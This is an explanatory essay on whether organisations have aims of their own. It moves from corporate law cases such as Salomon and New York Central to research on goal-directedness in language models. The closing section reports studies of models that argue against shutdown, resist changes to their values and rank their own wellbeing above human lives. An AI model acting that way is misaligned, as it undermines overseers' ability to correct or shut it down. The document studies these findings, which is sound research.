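| Bakery £20,000, savings £100,000 | No | £60,000 | £60,000 | £0 |
| Bakery £20,000, savings £100,000 | Yes | £20,000 | £80,000 | £20,000 |

Without a company, a single fund covers three quarters of what Ruth owes, wherever the money is. If a company owns the rich bakery, entity shielding lets the suppliers take their £80,000 from it first. The cousin gets Ruth's savings and, through her shares, the £20,000 left in the company. Limited liability has no effect here because the bakery can pay its debts. If the company owns the poor bakery instead, only limited liability affects the outcome. The suppliers can take only the bakery's £20,000, the cousin recovers everything and Ruth keeps £20,000.

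If Ruth owned the company with three friends, the cousin could seize her quarter of the shares but could not force a sale of the ovens to get a quarter of their price. Hansmann and colleagues call this liquidation protection. They reserve the term "strong" entity shielding for firms that have it, such as the modern business corporation. English partnerships got only the weaker kind, in 1683, when a court ruled that a bankrupt partnership's own creditors must be paid first.

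They also argue that entity shielding matters more than limited liability, though lawyers usually emphasise the latter. One reason they give is that owners can create limited liability by contract. Before the courts clearly approved of this, English firms put "limited" in their names and had suppliers agree not to pursue the shareholders. Entity shielding is much harder to arrange by contract, because every owner would have to get a waiver from everyone who ever lent to him personally. An owner who secretly skipped the waiver would borrow more cheaply, while his partners shared the risk. Entity shielding therefore needs a rule of property law, which can bind personal creditors without their agreement.

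The rule also leaves creditors with less to check. Hansmann and colleagues imagine a medieval merchant with stakes in a wool workshop in Florence, a trading house in Bruges and a bank in Rome. Without entity shielding, anyone who sells wool to the workshop on credit has to worry about the bank's finances as well.

Their historical evidence fits the argument reasonably well. The Medici could have limited their liability for their branches' debts, but they mostly did so only when trying out new managers, because the family's guarantee made borrowing cheaper. Siena reduced its bankers' liability for their partners' debts in 1310 and had lost its lead to Florence by the time it repealed the law in 1342. This is weaker evidence, since Siena's largest bank had already failed in 1298. But English companies with tradable shares flourished for more than a century while their owners' liability remained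 in doubt, and the authors know of almost no large modern firm without entity shielding.

Limited liability kept Salomon's suppliers from claiming his own property, though by 1896 he was suing as a pauper and had little left to take. His debentures also put him ahead of them for the £1,055 that remained in the company, which was probably most of what they could have won.

### What kind of thing is a corporation?

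Marshall's "artificial being" belongs to one of the three main theories of the corporation, the one that treats a corporation as a grant from the state. Dewey traces this theory to the rise of national governments, which saw guilds and religious bodies as rivals and insisted that any powers those bodies had came from the crown. The theory suggests that a government can attach whatever conditions it likes to the grant.

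On the aggregate theory, a corporation is only a name for its members. Justice Stephen Field used this idea to give a railroad a right in an 1882 California tax case, reasoning that a court should look through the corporation to the people who composed it and protect their property. Lopes also looked through Salomon's company, for seven independent members, but he did so to deny the company its independence.

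The German jurist Otto von Gierke and the English historian F. W. Maitland held that some groups are real entities. Maitland summarised Gierke's view as being that a corporate body is a real person that can itself will and act. On this view, the state recognises such groups rather than creating them. Of the three theories, this comes closest to treating an organisation as an independent principal.

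Dewey argued that none of these theories settles which rights a corporation should have, because lawyers had used each one for opposite purposes. Some called trade unions real persons to make them liable for damage, and others to raise their standing against outside control. Some denied that unions were persons to weaken their collective bargaining, and others to protect union funds from lawsuits. Innocent IV's fiction had made it easier to punish the members of a group. Business corporations used the same idea to argue that a body with no soul could do no wrong, which complicated the question of corporate guilt.

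Halsbury's speech in *Salomon* supports Dewey's point, although Halsbury was not trying to theorise. He called the company an "artificial creation of the Legislature" and also insisted that it was a "real thing". He needed only the words of the statute to decide the case, and either theory would have supported the same result.

Dewey held that a legal person is anything that has rights and duties, and that "person" means what the law makes it mean. He did not think the choice was arbitrary, because lawyers should base it on what follows from giving something rights and duties, rather than on an inner essence such as a will. Imposing legal duties on a tree is pointless because the tree behaves the same with or without them, whereas people and corporations act differently according to their duties. A company such as Salomon's passes this practical test only because Salomon acts differently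 when the company has duties. The test does not settle whose purposes the company serves.

### A separate person without separate aims

Salomon's company had a clear *boundary*. It had a registered name, a list of members and its own assets and debts, and the courts could distinguish it exactly from Salomon. But the lawsuit shows that it had no *aims* of its own. While Salomon was in charge, the company bought his business at his price. Once a liquidator was giving the instructions, the same legal person argued that the sale was a fraud and that Salomon should pay its debts.

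The company owned *resources* but depended on money that Salomon and his wife lent or raised for it. It had *continuance* in principle, since it could have outlived its founder, but he had the votes to wind it up at any time, and a creditor's lawsuit was enough to end it. Its *response to sanctions* also depended on Salomon, since a fine would have changed the company's behaviour only if he decided to change it. A rival bootmaker trying to predict the company's next move needed to study Salomon. The East India Company, by contrast, kept its aims when its directors changed.

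Later courts treated a company as separate from its owner even when one man filled every role in it. A New Zealand pilot named Lee owned virtually all of a crop-dusting company, ran it as governing director for life and hired himself as its only pilot. He died in a crash, and his widow claimed compensation for the death of an employee. New Zealand's Court of Appeal rejected her claim, reasoning that a man could not both give orders and receive them. The Privy Council in London reversed the decision in 1960, holding that the company had given the orders and Lee had obeyed them. The same separation worked against Macaura, the owner of an Irish estate, who sold his timber to a company he wholly owned but insured the timber in his own name. When it burned, the insurers refused to pay, and the House of Lords agreed with them in 1925 because the timber belonged to the company.

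Legal separateness is therefore poor evidence of independent aims. An investigator who finds a company's name on a bank account knows who legally owns the money, but still has to find out who decides how to spend it. The same would be true if an AI system ran the company.

### When courts look behind the company

Courts sometimes disregard the separation, which lawyers call piercing or lifting the corporate veil. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man agreed to sell some land, then transferred it to a company he controlled to keep it from the buyer. The judge called the company a sham and ordered both the man and the company to complete the sale. Cooke agrees with the result but thinks the reasoning was unnecessary, because the company knew about the buyer's claim when it took the land, so ordinary property law already bound it. He adds that an order against the company makes sense only if the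 company exists.

Judges have been reluctant to go further. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), workers at a Texas factory sued over disease that they blamed on asbestos from an English company's South African mines. The group sold asbestos in America through separate companies. An English court refused to enforce the Texas judgment against the parent, holding that the parent could lawfully arrange its business to gain from American sales while avoiding American liability. Lord Watson had told Salomon's suppliers to check the register, but that advice doesn't help someone who breathes in dust at work and never chose to deal with the company. Hansmann and colleagues argue that limited liability against such victims cannot rest on contract, and that there is reason to doubt it is efficient.

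In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), Lord Sumption confined veil-piercing in English law to cases in which someone uses a company he controls to evade an existing legal obligation. The case concerned seven houses in the names of companies that an oil trader controlled. His former wife won them without veil-piercing, because the UK Supreme Court found that the companies held the houses on trust for him. In *Salomon*, the Court of Appeal had also found a trust, but it inferred one over the whole business from Salomon's control of the company, whereas the judges in *Prest* relied on evidence about how the companies had acquired each house.

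Courts sometimes look behind a company to the people who control it, even when nobody has abused the company. During the First World War, the Continental Tyre company sued Daimler in England for an unpaid debt. Continental was registered in England, but Germans held all but one of its shares, and Daimler argued that paying it would be trading with the enemy. In 1916 the House of Lords held that such a company could count as an enemy because of who controlled it. One of the judges was Halsbury, who had refused to look behind Salomon's company twenty years earlier.

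## New York Central v. United States and the company's own intent

*Salomon* settled that a company could own property and owe debts as a separate person, but not whether it could commit a crime that requires intent. A company has no mind, so a court can convict it of such a crime only by treating someone's state of mind as the company's. Lawyers call the rules for doing this attribution. American judges adopted a very broad rule in 1909 in *New York Central v. United States*, a case about sugar shipping rates, while British judges kept a narrow one, which Parliament has only recently supplemented.

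### Secret rebates on sugar

*New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1909, concerned refunds on sugar shipped by rail from New York to Detroit. In the spring of 1904 the published rate was 23 cents per 100 pounds. The railroad's traffic managers agreed by letter that W. H. Edgar & Son, a Detroit sugar dealer, would pay only 18 cents after refunds, because otherwise Edgar might have shipped by water. The railroad first collected the full rate. An agent of the sugar refiners then claimed the difference from Fred Pomeroy, the assistant traffic manager, who passed the claims to a freight manager in Buffalo. The refunds were sent as bank drafts, which the railroad ultimately funded.

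Federal law required railroads to publish their rates and charge everyone the same. The Elkins Act of 1903 added that whatever a carrier's officer, agent or employee did "within the scope of his employment" was also the act of the carrier. A jury convicted both Pomeroy and the railroad on six counts. Pomeroy's fine was $1,000 a count, and the railroad's was $18,000 a count, or $108,000 in all.

One of the claims was for $1,524.99. At 5 cents per 100 pounds, that implies about three million pounds of sugar, on which the railroads kept some $5,490 after the rebate. They gained at most that amount, since they also had to pay to haul the sugar. With a fine of $18,000, such a deal loses money on average unless the chance of conviction is below about 30 per cent.

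The railroad's lawyers objected that fining a corporation for a crime by the people who control it meant "punishing the innocent for the guilty", because the money belonged to the shareholders. Neither the shareholders nor the board had approved the rebates, and neither could lawfully have authorised a crime. The lawyers could cite William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law, who had written that a corporation could not commit treason, felony or any other crime, although its members could.

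The Court upheld the convictions. Justice William Day began from the civil law, under which companies already paid damages for wrongs that employees committed in the course of their work, even against express orders. He thought it "only a step farther" to impute a rate-setter's act to the railroad and fine the company. He saw no good reason why a company should not answer for its agents' knowledge and purposes when the crime consisted of purposely doing what a statute forbade. He accepted that corporations could not commit some crimes, but he did not list them.

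Day also quoted a treatise's argument that if a corporation can level mountains and run trains, "it can intend to do it". This is a poor argument, since a steam shovel can level a mountain without intending to. His practical argument was much better. He wrote that laws against rebates had failed while only individuals faced punishment, because the rebates benefited the corporations "of which the individuals were but the instruments". Day treated the managers as the instruments and the railroad as the party whose purposes they served.

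Justice Day never really answered the objection that punishing a company punishes its innocent shareholders. He treated it as a claim that corporations cannot commit crimes at all, which was easier to reject, and added that the company that profits should pay.

### Whose intent counts as the company's

American federal courts later applied the 1909 rule to employees at any level. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels for taking part in a boycott. A purchasing agent at its hotel in Portland, Oregon, had threatened to stop buying from a supplier that refused to contribute to a fund for attracting conventions to the city. His managers had told him not to do this, and he said he had acted out of personal pique. The agent's state of mind was therefore poor evidence of what Hilton wanted.

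The main limit on the American rule is that the employee must have meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes this requirement as an important part of the policy argument for blaming the company.

A prosecutor may also find that no single employee knew enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

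Pooling what employees know can establish a company's knowledge more readily than its intent. Three clerks who each know one harmless fact may together have all the facts, but that doesn't mean any of them meant to break the law. The appeals court in the bank's case still looked for separate evidence of wilfulness, and found it in the bank's indifference to its duties. In 2010 another federal appeals court, in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC, refused to let a jury infer a guilty state of mind by combining what different employees innocently knew.

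English judges looked only at the top of the company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket had advertised cut-price washing powder when only full-price packs were on sale. The House of Lords held that a store manager's conduct was not Tesco's, because he did not represent its "directing mind and will". According to Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), frustration with this rule peaked in 2018, when the High Court considered payments to Qatari investors that prosecutors alleged Barclays had disguised as fees for services. The chief executive and the finance director were involved, but the court found that even they were not the bank's directing mind for this purpose, because they lacked full authority to do the deal without the board. The cases against individual executives failed too. A judge ruled in 2019 that the chief executive had no case to answer, a jury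 acquitted three others in 2020, and the finance director never stood trial.

The English rule made it easiest to convict companies like Salomon's, where one man's intent was obviously the company's. A large company was safer if its directors knew little. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, pointed out this perverse effect in 2022 but did not recommend the American rule. Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* describes that rule as making corporate guilt too easy to establish and leaving too much to prosecutors.

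### The United Kingdom's senior manager rule

Parliament first avoided the problem of intent by creating offences that do not require a prosecutor to prove that the company intended anything. The Bribery Act 2010 made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery by someone acting for it, unless the company could show that it had adequate procedures. Similar offences followed for tax evasion in 2017 and fraud in 2023. A speaker from the Serious Fraud Office said at a July 2026 meeting, which Red Lion Chambers recorded, that settlements under the bribery offence had brought the Treasury more than £1 billion since 2015.

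The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 then changed the rule of attribution. If a senior manager committed an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, while acting within the actual or apparent scope of his authority, the company was guilty of it too. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, calls the Act Parliament's first significant change to the common law on corporate crime. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced this rule with a version that covers every criminal offence.

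A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. According to the UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes to the Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), this includes people with significant roles in human resources or strategic compliance, whatever their job title. The company can be guilty even if nobody authorised the crime. If a finance chief lies about the company's accounts, the company is guilty because making statements about the accounts is part of the job.

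Section 250 reaches fewer people than the American rule, but unlike that rule, it doesn't require them to have intended to benefit the company. Slaughter and May give the example of a senior manager who fraudulently moves company money into his own account, which could in principle make the company guilty of a fraud against itself. Good compliance procedures are no defence, so a lot depends on whether prosecutors think a case is in the public interest.

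By May 2026, prosecutors had brought no case under the 2023 version of the rule, although it had been in force for more than two years. For most of the newly covered offences, they cannot offer a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company typically pays a penalty and reforms itself to avoid a trial. Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026) reports that early in the year the Serious Fraud Office's case against London Mining collapsed, though the office also secured its first such agreement in several years.

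### French on how companies decide

All these rules attribute to the company the state of mind of one or more people. The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can have intentions of its own because it has a procedure for making decisions. He called this procedure its internal decision structure. It consists of a chart of who may decide what and a set of rules, usually drawn from the company's established policy, for recognising which decisions count as the company's.

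At New York Central, the first part gave the traffic managers authority to set rates. The second would have included the railroad's basic business policy, such as winning freight from competing routes. If Pomeroy had spent the money on a horse, he would have acted outside the structure, and the act would have been his alone. But he granted a rebate to keep sugar off the water route, and French's account lets us describe that as both Pomeroy's act and the railroad's. Pomeroy's reason might have been to win a promotion, while the railroad's was to keep the traffic.

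French's test distinguishes cases that the American rule treats alike. The Hilton agent had authority to buy supplies, but he acted against instructions and out of spite, so it is hard to call the threat Hilton's decision. The test is harder to apply when policies are unwritten. A company may forbid bribery in its handbook but promote the people who pay bribes, and French needs a way to decide which is the policy. Under Dennett's rule, we would choose whichever better predicts what the company does next.

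Manuel Velasquez (1983), in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do*, objected that an intention belongs to whoever forms it and carries it out with his own body. On his view, talk of a company's intentions is only a way of describing what its members plan and do. French later relied more on the idea of a plan, which a company can adopt and follow over years without having anything like a desire. This makes French's argument easier to defend but leaves open whether the company's plan ever differs from what its members want.

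### A vote that contradicts itself

Christian List and Philip Pettit showed how it can differ. In *Group Agency* (2011) they discuss a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if the contract forbade him to do a certain thing and he did it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
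| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Two of the three judges think the contract forbade the act, and two think the defendant did it. Together those findings make him liable, yet two judges say he is not. The court can either keep the majority's verdict without coherent reasons for it, or follow the majority's findings and hold him liable against the view of most of its members.

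With three conditions instead of two, a court can reach a conclusion that all three judges reject. This happens when each judge rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, and the court follows its findings on the conditions.

A court can take all its votes on the same afternoon, but a company usually makes its decisions months apart, and other people rely on the early ones. Suppose a firm has three directors, Ana, Ben and Carla, and can pay for a new factory only by borrowing or by cutting its dividend. In January, Ana and Ben vote against borrowing, so the firm promises its bank not to borrow. In March, Ana and Carla outvote Ben, and the firm signs a contract for the factory. In June the builder asks for payment, and the board has to consider cutting the dividend. Only Ana is in favour. Ben is against the cut because he never wanted the factory, and Carla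 is against it because she would have borrowed.

If the board follows the majority again, the firm will have promised not to borrow, agreed to build, and paid out the cash it needed for building. It will then have to break its word to somebody. A firm that does this often will soon find nobody willing to lend to it or build for it, so it has a strong reason to treat its earlier decisions as binding. The board therefore cuts the dividend, although two of its three directors oppose the cut. An investor could have predicted this by reading the minutes for January and March, but would have got it wrong by asking each director about the dividend.

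List and Pettit call an organisation that manages its judgements in this way a group agent. We cannot infer its judgements and aims from those of its members one by one. The argument doesn't require the members to be human, so it could also apply to a swarm of AI agents that exchange information and divide work among themselves.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule avoids this problem in general if it accepts any consistent set of views from members, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. To avoid the problem, a group has to give up one of these conditions. Ana's board gave up the third when it let the earlier votes settle the later one. Salomon's company in effect gave up the second because Salomon decided everything, so its views were as consistent as his.

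If each of three members is equally likely to say yes or no to each of two premises, independently of the others, 6 of the 64 possible combinations produce the contradiction, or about 9 per cent. In very large groups the figure approaches 25 per cent. Real directors talk to each other and tend to agree, so the figure is probably lower for them. They can also vote to get the outcome they want. If Ben had foreseen the result in March, he might have offered to support borrowing after all, and the board would have kept the dividend. The group's position can differ from its members' only as long as they answer each question on its merits and respect the answers already given.

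The decision to cut the dividend came from the board's procedure and its past, and most of the people responsible for it did not want it. But Ana, Ben and Carla supplied every premise, so List and Pettit do not establish that companies have purposes nobody gave them.

### The firm as a web of contracts

Jensen and Meckling would have rejected the idea that a company has its own intent, since they saw a firm as a web of contracts in which only the people have aims. They thought it seriously misleading to ask what a firm's objective should be, or whether it has social responsibilities. They would explain the sugar rebates by the terms on which the railroad employed its traffic managers. If a manager's career depends on how much freight he attracts and the company pays for the rebates, he will offer them whether or not the railroad has any intent of its own.

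Employees' incentives can be the better explanation of what a company does. They explain the Hilton agent's conduct more easily than any theory about Hilton does. They also explain the conduct of the East India Company's servants in Bengal, who grew rich while their employer ran out of money. This explanation also suggests where to intervene, since a company can change its bonus scheme.

People who deal with a firm from outside rarely know its contracts, yet they still have to predict what it will do. A federal official in 1904 could not read the traffic managers' terms of employment. He could see that the railroad wanted the sugar traffic and that the water route was open, so he could expect rebates from whoever held Pomeroy's job. Economists studying markets similarly assume that a firm maximises profit and work out how it will respond to a tax, without examining its payroll. Jensen and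 Meckling can accept this as useful shorthand. By Dennett's rule, outsiders should keep ascribing an aim to the firm as long as doing so predicts correctly as managers come and go, and stop when they see the firm's people acting against that aim.

New York Central does fairly well on the five questions. Its *boundary* followed the scope of each employee's authority, which was clear enough for setting rates. It will be less clear under section 250, where critics have asked whether a company is guilty if a manager drives dangerously between meetings. Its *aim* of keeping traffic did not depend on who was in office. Its *resources* were its own, including the money for the rebates. It had *continuance*, since the business outlasted everyone in the case and merged in 1968. The remaining question is its *response to sanctions*, on which there is a good deal of evidence from other companies.

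### Whether fines change what companies do

Some of the clearest evidence comes from American paper mills. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) compared fines for water pollution with the mills' later discharges. In the year after a state fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two thirds. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, apparently because they now took the regulator seriously. Warnings and other non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

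*The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Joseph Sidak, 1981) found something similar among bakers, who reduced their mark-ups on bread after the government prosecuted price-fixing. The paper attributed this mostly to the private lawsuits that tended to follow, because criminal fines were then small.

Both studies concern conduct that a regulator or a customer can measure. Results are weaker for corporate crime in general. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a research review by Sally Simpson and colleagues (2014), found little sign that legal punishment alone deters much. The effects were more consistent where regulators combined measures, such as inspections and penalties.

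Large companies also reoffend. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, which Pfizer had bought, pleaded guilty to promoting a drug for unapproved uses, and the two companies paid $430 million. In 2009 Pfizer paid $2.3 billion over similar conduct with other drugs. One of the prosecutors said Pfizer had been breaking the same laws in other parts of its business while its lawyers were in his office settling the first case. A person who behaved like this would not seem very deterred, though the first penalty may have had some effect, since nobody knows what Pfizer would have done without it.

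One reason may be that fines can discourage a company from policing itself, as Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). If a firm's employees commit ten crimes a year and the authorities discover 20 per cent of them, the firm pays two fines. Suppose it could hire investigators who would reduce the crimes to six but leave records that raise the discovery rate to 50 per cent. It would then pay three fines plus the investigators' salaries, so a firm that responds rationally to fines would not hire them. The law can correct this by reducing the penalty for firms that look for crimes and report them. The British failure-to-prevent offences do part of this by giving firms with good procedures a defence, while Section 250 leaves it to prosecutors.

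### Who bears the penalty

The railroad's objection persists because a company cannot go to prison and any money it pays comes from somebody, usually said to be the shareholders. Many shareholders will have profited from the crime, but those who profited may not be the ones who pay. An investor who sold New York Central shares in 1905 kept his part of the gain from the sugar traffic, while the buyer bore the seller's part of the fine.

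Investors can lose much more than the fine. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied American companies that regulators had caught misstating their accounts and estimated that the damage to the companies' reputations cost shareholders more than seven times as much as all the legal penalties combined. Karpoff had found no comparable loss of reputation in an earlier study of companies that broke environmental laws. This makes sense if people avoid firms that might cheat them and care less about firms that harm strangers. Fines therefore matter most when the victims never chose to deal with the company, as with the Texas workers who sued Cape Industries.

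Convicting a company can also hurt its employees. When a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, the firm had about 28,000 American staff, few of whom had worked on Enron's accounts. It gave up auditing public companies and soon had almost no business left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to help the staff. However, Andersen had been losing clients before the verdict, and its collapse seems to have been unusual. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Gabriel Markoff (2013) looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none.

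The objection is strong if punishment must be deserved, since most shareholders and employees did nothing wrong. It is weaker against fines meant as a deterrent, because shareholders choose the board, the board sets the managers' terms, and a fine gives both a reason to change what the managers do. Every step depends on people who want to avoid losing money, and anyone who wants to penalise an AI system directly would have to find a substitute for them.

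John Coffee, in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981), proposed a penalty meant to spare employees. A convicted company would issue new shares to a public fund for victims instead of paying cash, so it would not need to close plants or raise prices. The new shares would dilute the stakes of existing shareholders and of any managers who held shares or options.

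## Experiments on whether language models have aims of their own

Researchers can ask a language model what it wants, but its answers are hard to interpret. The model learned to write by imitating people, who often write about what they want, so it would probably talk about its wants whether or not it had any.

Developers first train a language model to continue text from an enormous collection, then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant. Whoever deploys the model adds instructions in a prompt. An aim that appears in the model's behaviour could come from either stage of training or from the prompt, and much of the dispute over the experiments is about which of these is the source.

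### What would count as evidence

As with any other system, the main sign that a model has an aim of its own is that it keeps working towards the same result when its setting and instructions change. It should do so even when that means sacrificing something else, such as success at its assigned task. By Dennett's rule, someone who knows the aim should also predict the model's behaviour better than someone who has only read the prompt.

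A *stated* aim is what the model says it wants when asked. An *inferred* aim is one a researcher calculates from many of the model's choices. A *behavioural* aim is a result the model steers towards while it works. A person can say he wants to save money, choose the thrifty option throughout a questionnaire and still spend his whole salary, so evidence for one kind of aim is weak evidence for the others.

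A model that argues against its own shutdown may have a stable aim of staying in operation. It may instead have picked up the aim from the prompt, perhaps because its instructions describe an urgent mission or because another agent has passed the goal on. Or it may be playing a role it learned in training, that of a fictional computer that refuses to let anyone turn it off. *R²A* (2026) summarises a theory of such roles by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, called the persona selection model. On this theory, the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training and the conversation determine which one it expresses.

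### A test based on changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a formal test for agents of any kind. Under this test, a system is an agent if it would adapt its behaviour to a change in how its actions affect the world. A firm qualifies if it would change its prices on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe does not, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

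Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right, and 0.30 if it heads left.

The experimenter now changes how the world works and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese starts heading left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips to the opposite square three times in four, it should also head left, because it will then usually end up on the right.

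The test must also separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The experimenter first makes the cheese arrive at random, wherever the mouse goes. A mouse that wants cheese then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. The cheese was an end in itself, because the mouse adapted to where it was even though nothing further depended on it. As a final check, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. If the mouse still changes its choices when the cheese moves, it is not choosing them for their consequences.

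A thermostat that turns on a heater when the room falls below 20 degrees fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat's designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

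The same reasoning applies to most programs that learn by trial and error. Suppose a developer rewards a program for reaching the exit on the right of a maze, then stops its learning. If an engineer reverses the controls, the program still presses "right" and walks away from the exit. Retraining it with the reversed controls would produce a program that presses "left". The training process adapts to the change, but the trained program's rule for choosing actions does not. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

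A language model is a harder case. Developers usually freeze it before release too, but it can read in its prompt that the controls work backwards and adjust its behavior. It can therefore pass the test within one conversation, but the goal it pursues may have come from the prompt, and the test doesn't reveal a goal's source. The test can also miss an aim, since a system that fails to adapt may not have noticed the change. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly under a set of assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best choice available to it. No language model does that, so the proof doesn't cover language models, though the test may still work on them.

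### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

Kenton's test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses Dennett's rule to define a numerical score. The score is how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. To allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly, the observer considers every level of success at the goal, finds the most random behaviour that would achieve each level, and uses whichever best predicts the system's actions.

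For a choice between two options, the score is the average logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the system's actual choice, minus the logarithm of ½. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each option a probability of 0.5 would average ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and so does one that always runs away from it, because it is unlikely to avoid the cheese so reliably by accident.

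The result depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. Any program that acts predictably gets the top score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. The observer has to measure some effect of the text instead, and may miss the one that matters. The score can also change with the setting. When the exit is on the right, a program that always heads for the exit behaves the same as one that always heads right, and an observer can tell them apart only if the exit moves.

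Researchers have also tested how well language models pursue goals they are given. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) first measured what models could do on small subtasks, then whether they used those abilities on a larger task. Most did not use them fully, especially when they had to gather information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) had a model navigate a grid and found that it contained a rough internal map of its own position and the goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) located parts of models that encode the next step of a coding task. The information in those parts could make a model perform the step in a different programming language, so it seems to represent the step itself and not just the next few words.

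These results weaken the claim that language models only imitate how people talk about goals. But the goals all came from the task, and a very good instrument would represent its user's goal in the same way. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* also used its method to read the intentions of a misaligned model, which is closer to looking for aims that no one assigned.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for aims that nobody had assigned. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then counted how often each outcome was chosen.

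They then fitted a number, or utility, to each outcome. Because models do not always give the same answer, Mazeika and colleagues treated an outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and variances of 0.5. The model should choose the best outcome over the middle one 69 per cent of the time, the middle over the worst 69 per cent of the time, and the best over the worst 84 per cent of the time. If it chose between the best and the worst by tossing a coin, no set of means could fit all three figures. A good fit therefore means that the choices are consistent with one another.

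The fit improved with model size. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some rankings were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their values.

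Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Their results show that the answers are not random. But they infer the utilities from stated preferences, and neither answer had consequences for the models. The models' rankings also became more alike as the models got larger, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping training text. We would expect this if models had learned a common way of answering such questions, or a common role, whether or not they would act on the answers.

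### How wording changes the answers

A stable preference should not depend on how the options are labeled or ordered. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards, and found that some changed their answers when the options were reordered or relabeled from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y". Across eight versions of the surrounding story, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others' barely changed.

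Mazeika and colleagues dealt with order effects by averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. This is a reasonable way to estimate an average preference, but the average can look stable even when the model ranks outcomes differently from one conversation to the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings explained one model's choices better than a single ranking did.

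The prompt can also supply a preference directly. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between travel options and calculated how much the models were implicitly willing to pay for each feature. The amounts rose when the prompt described a business traveller or listed expensive past choices, and fell when it described a student or listed cheap ones. The models were pursuing the customer's aims, as a travel assistant should. Someone who mistook those aims for the models' own would mispredict the models' choices once the customer changed.

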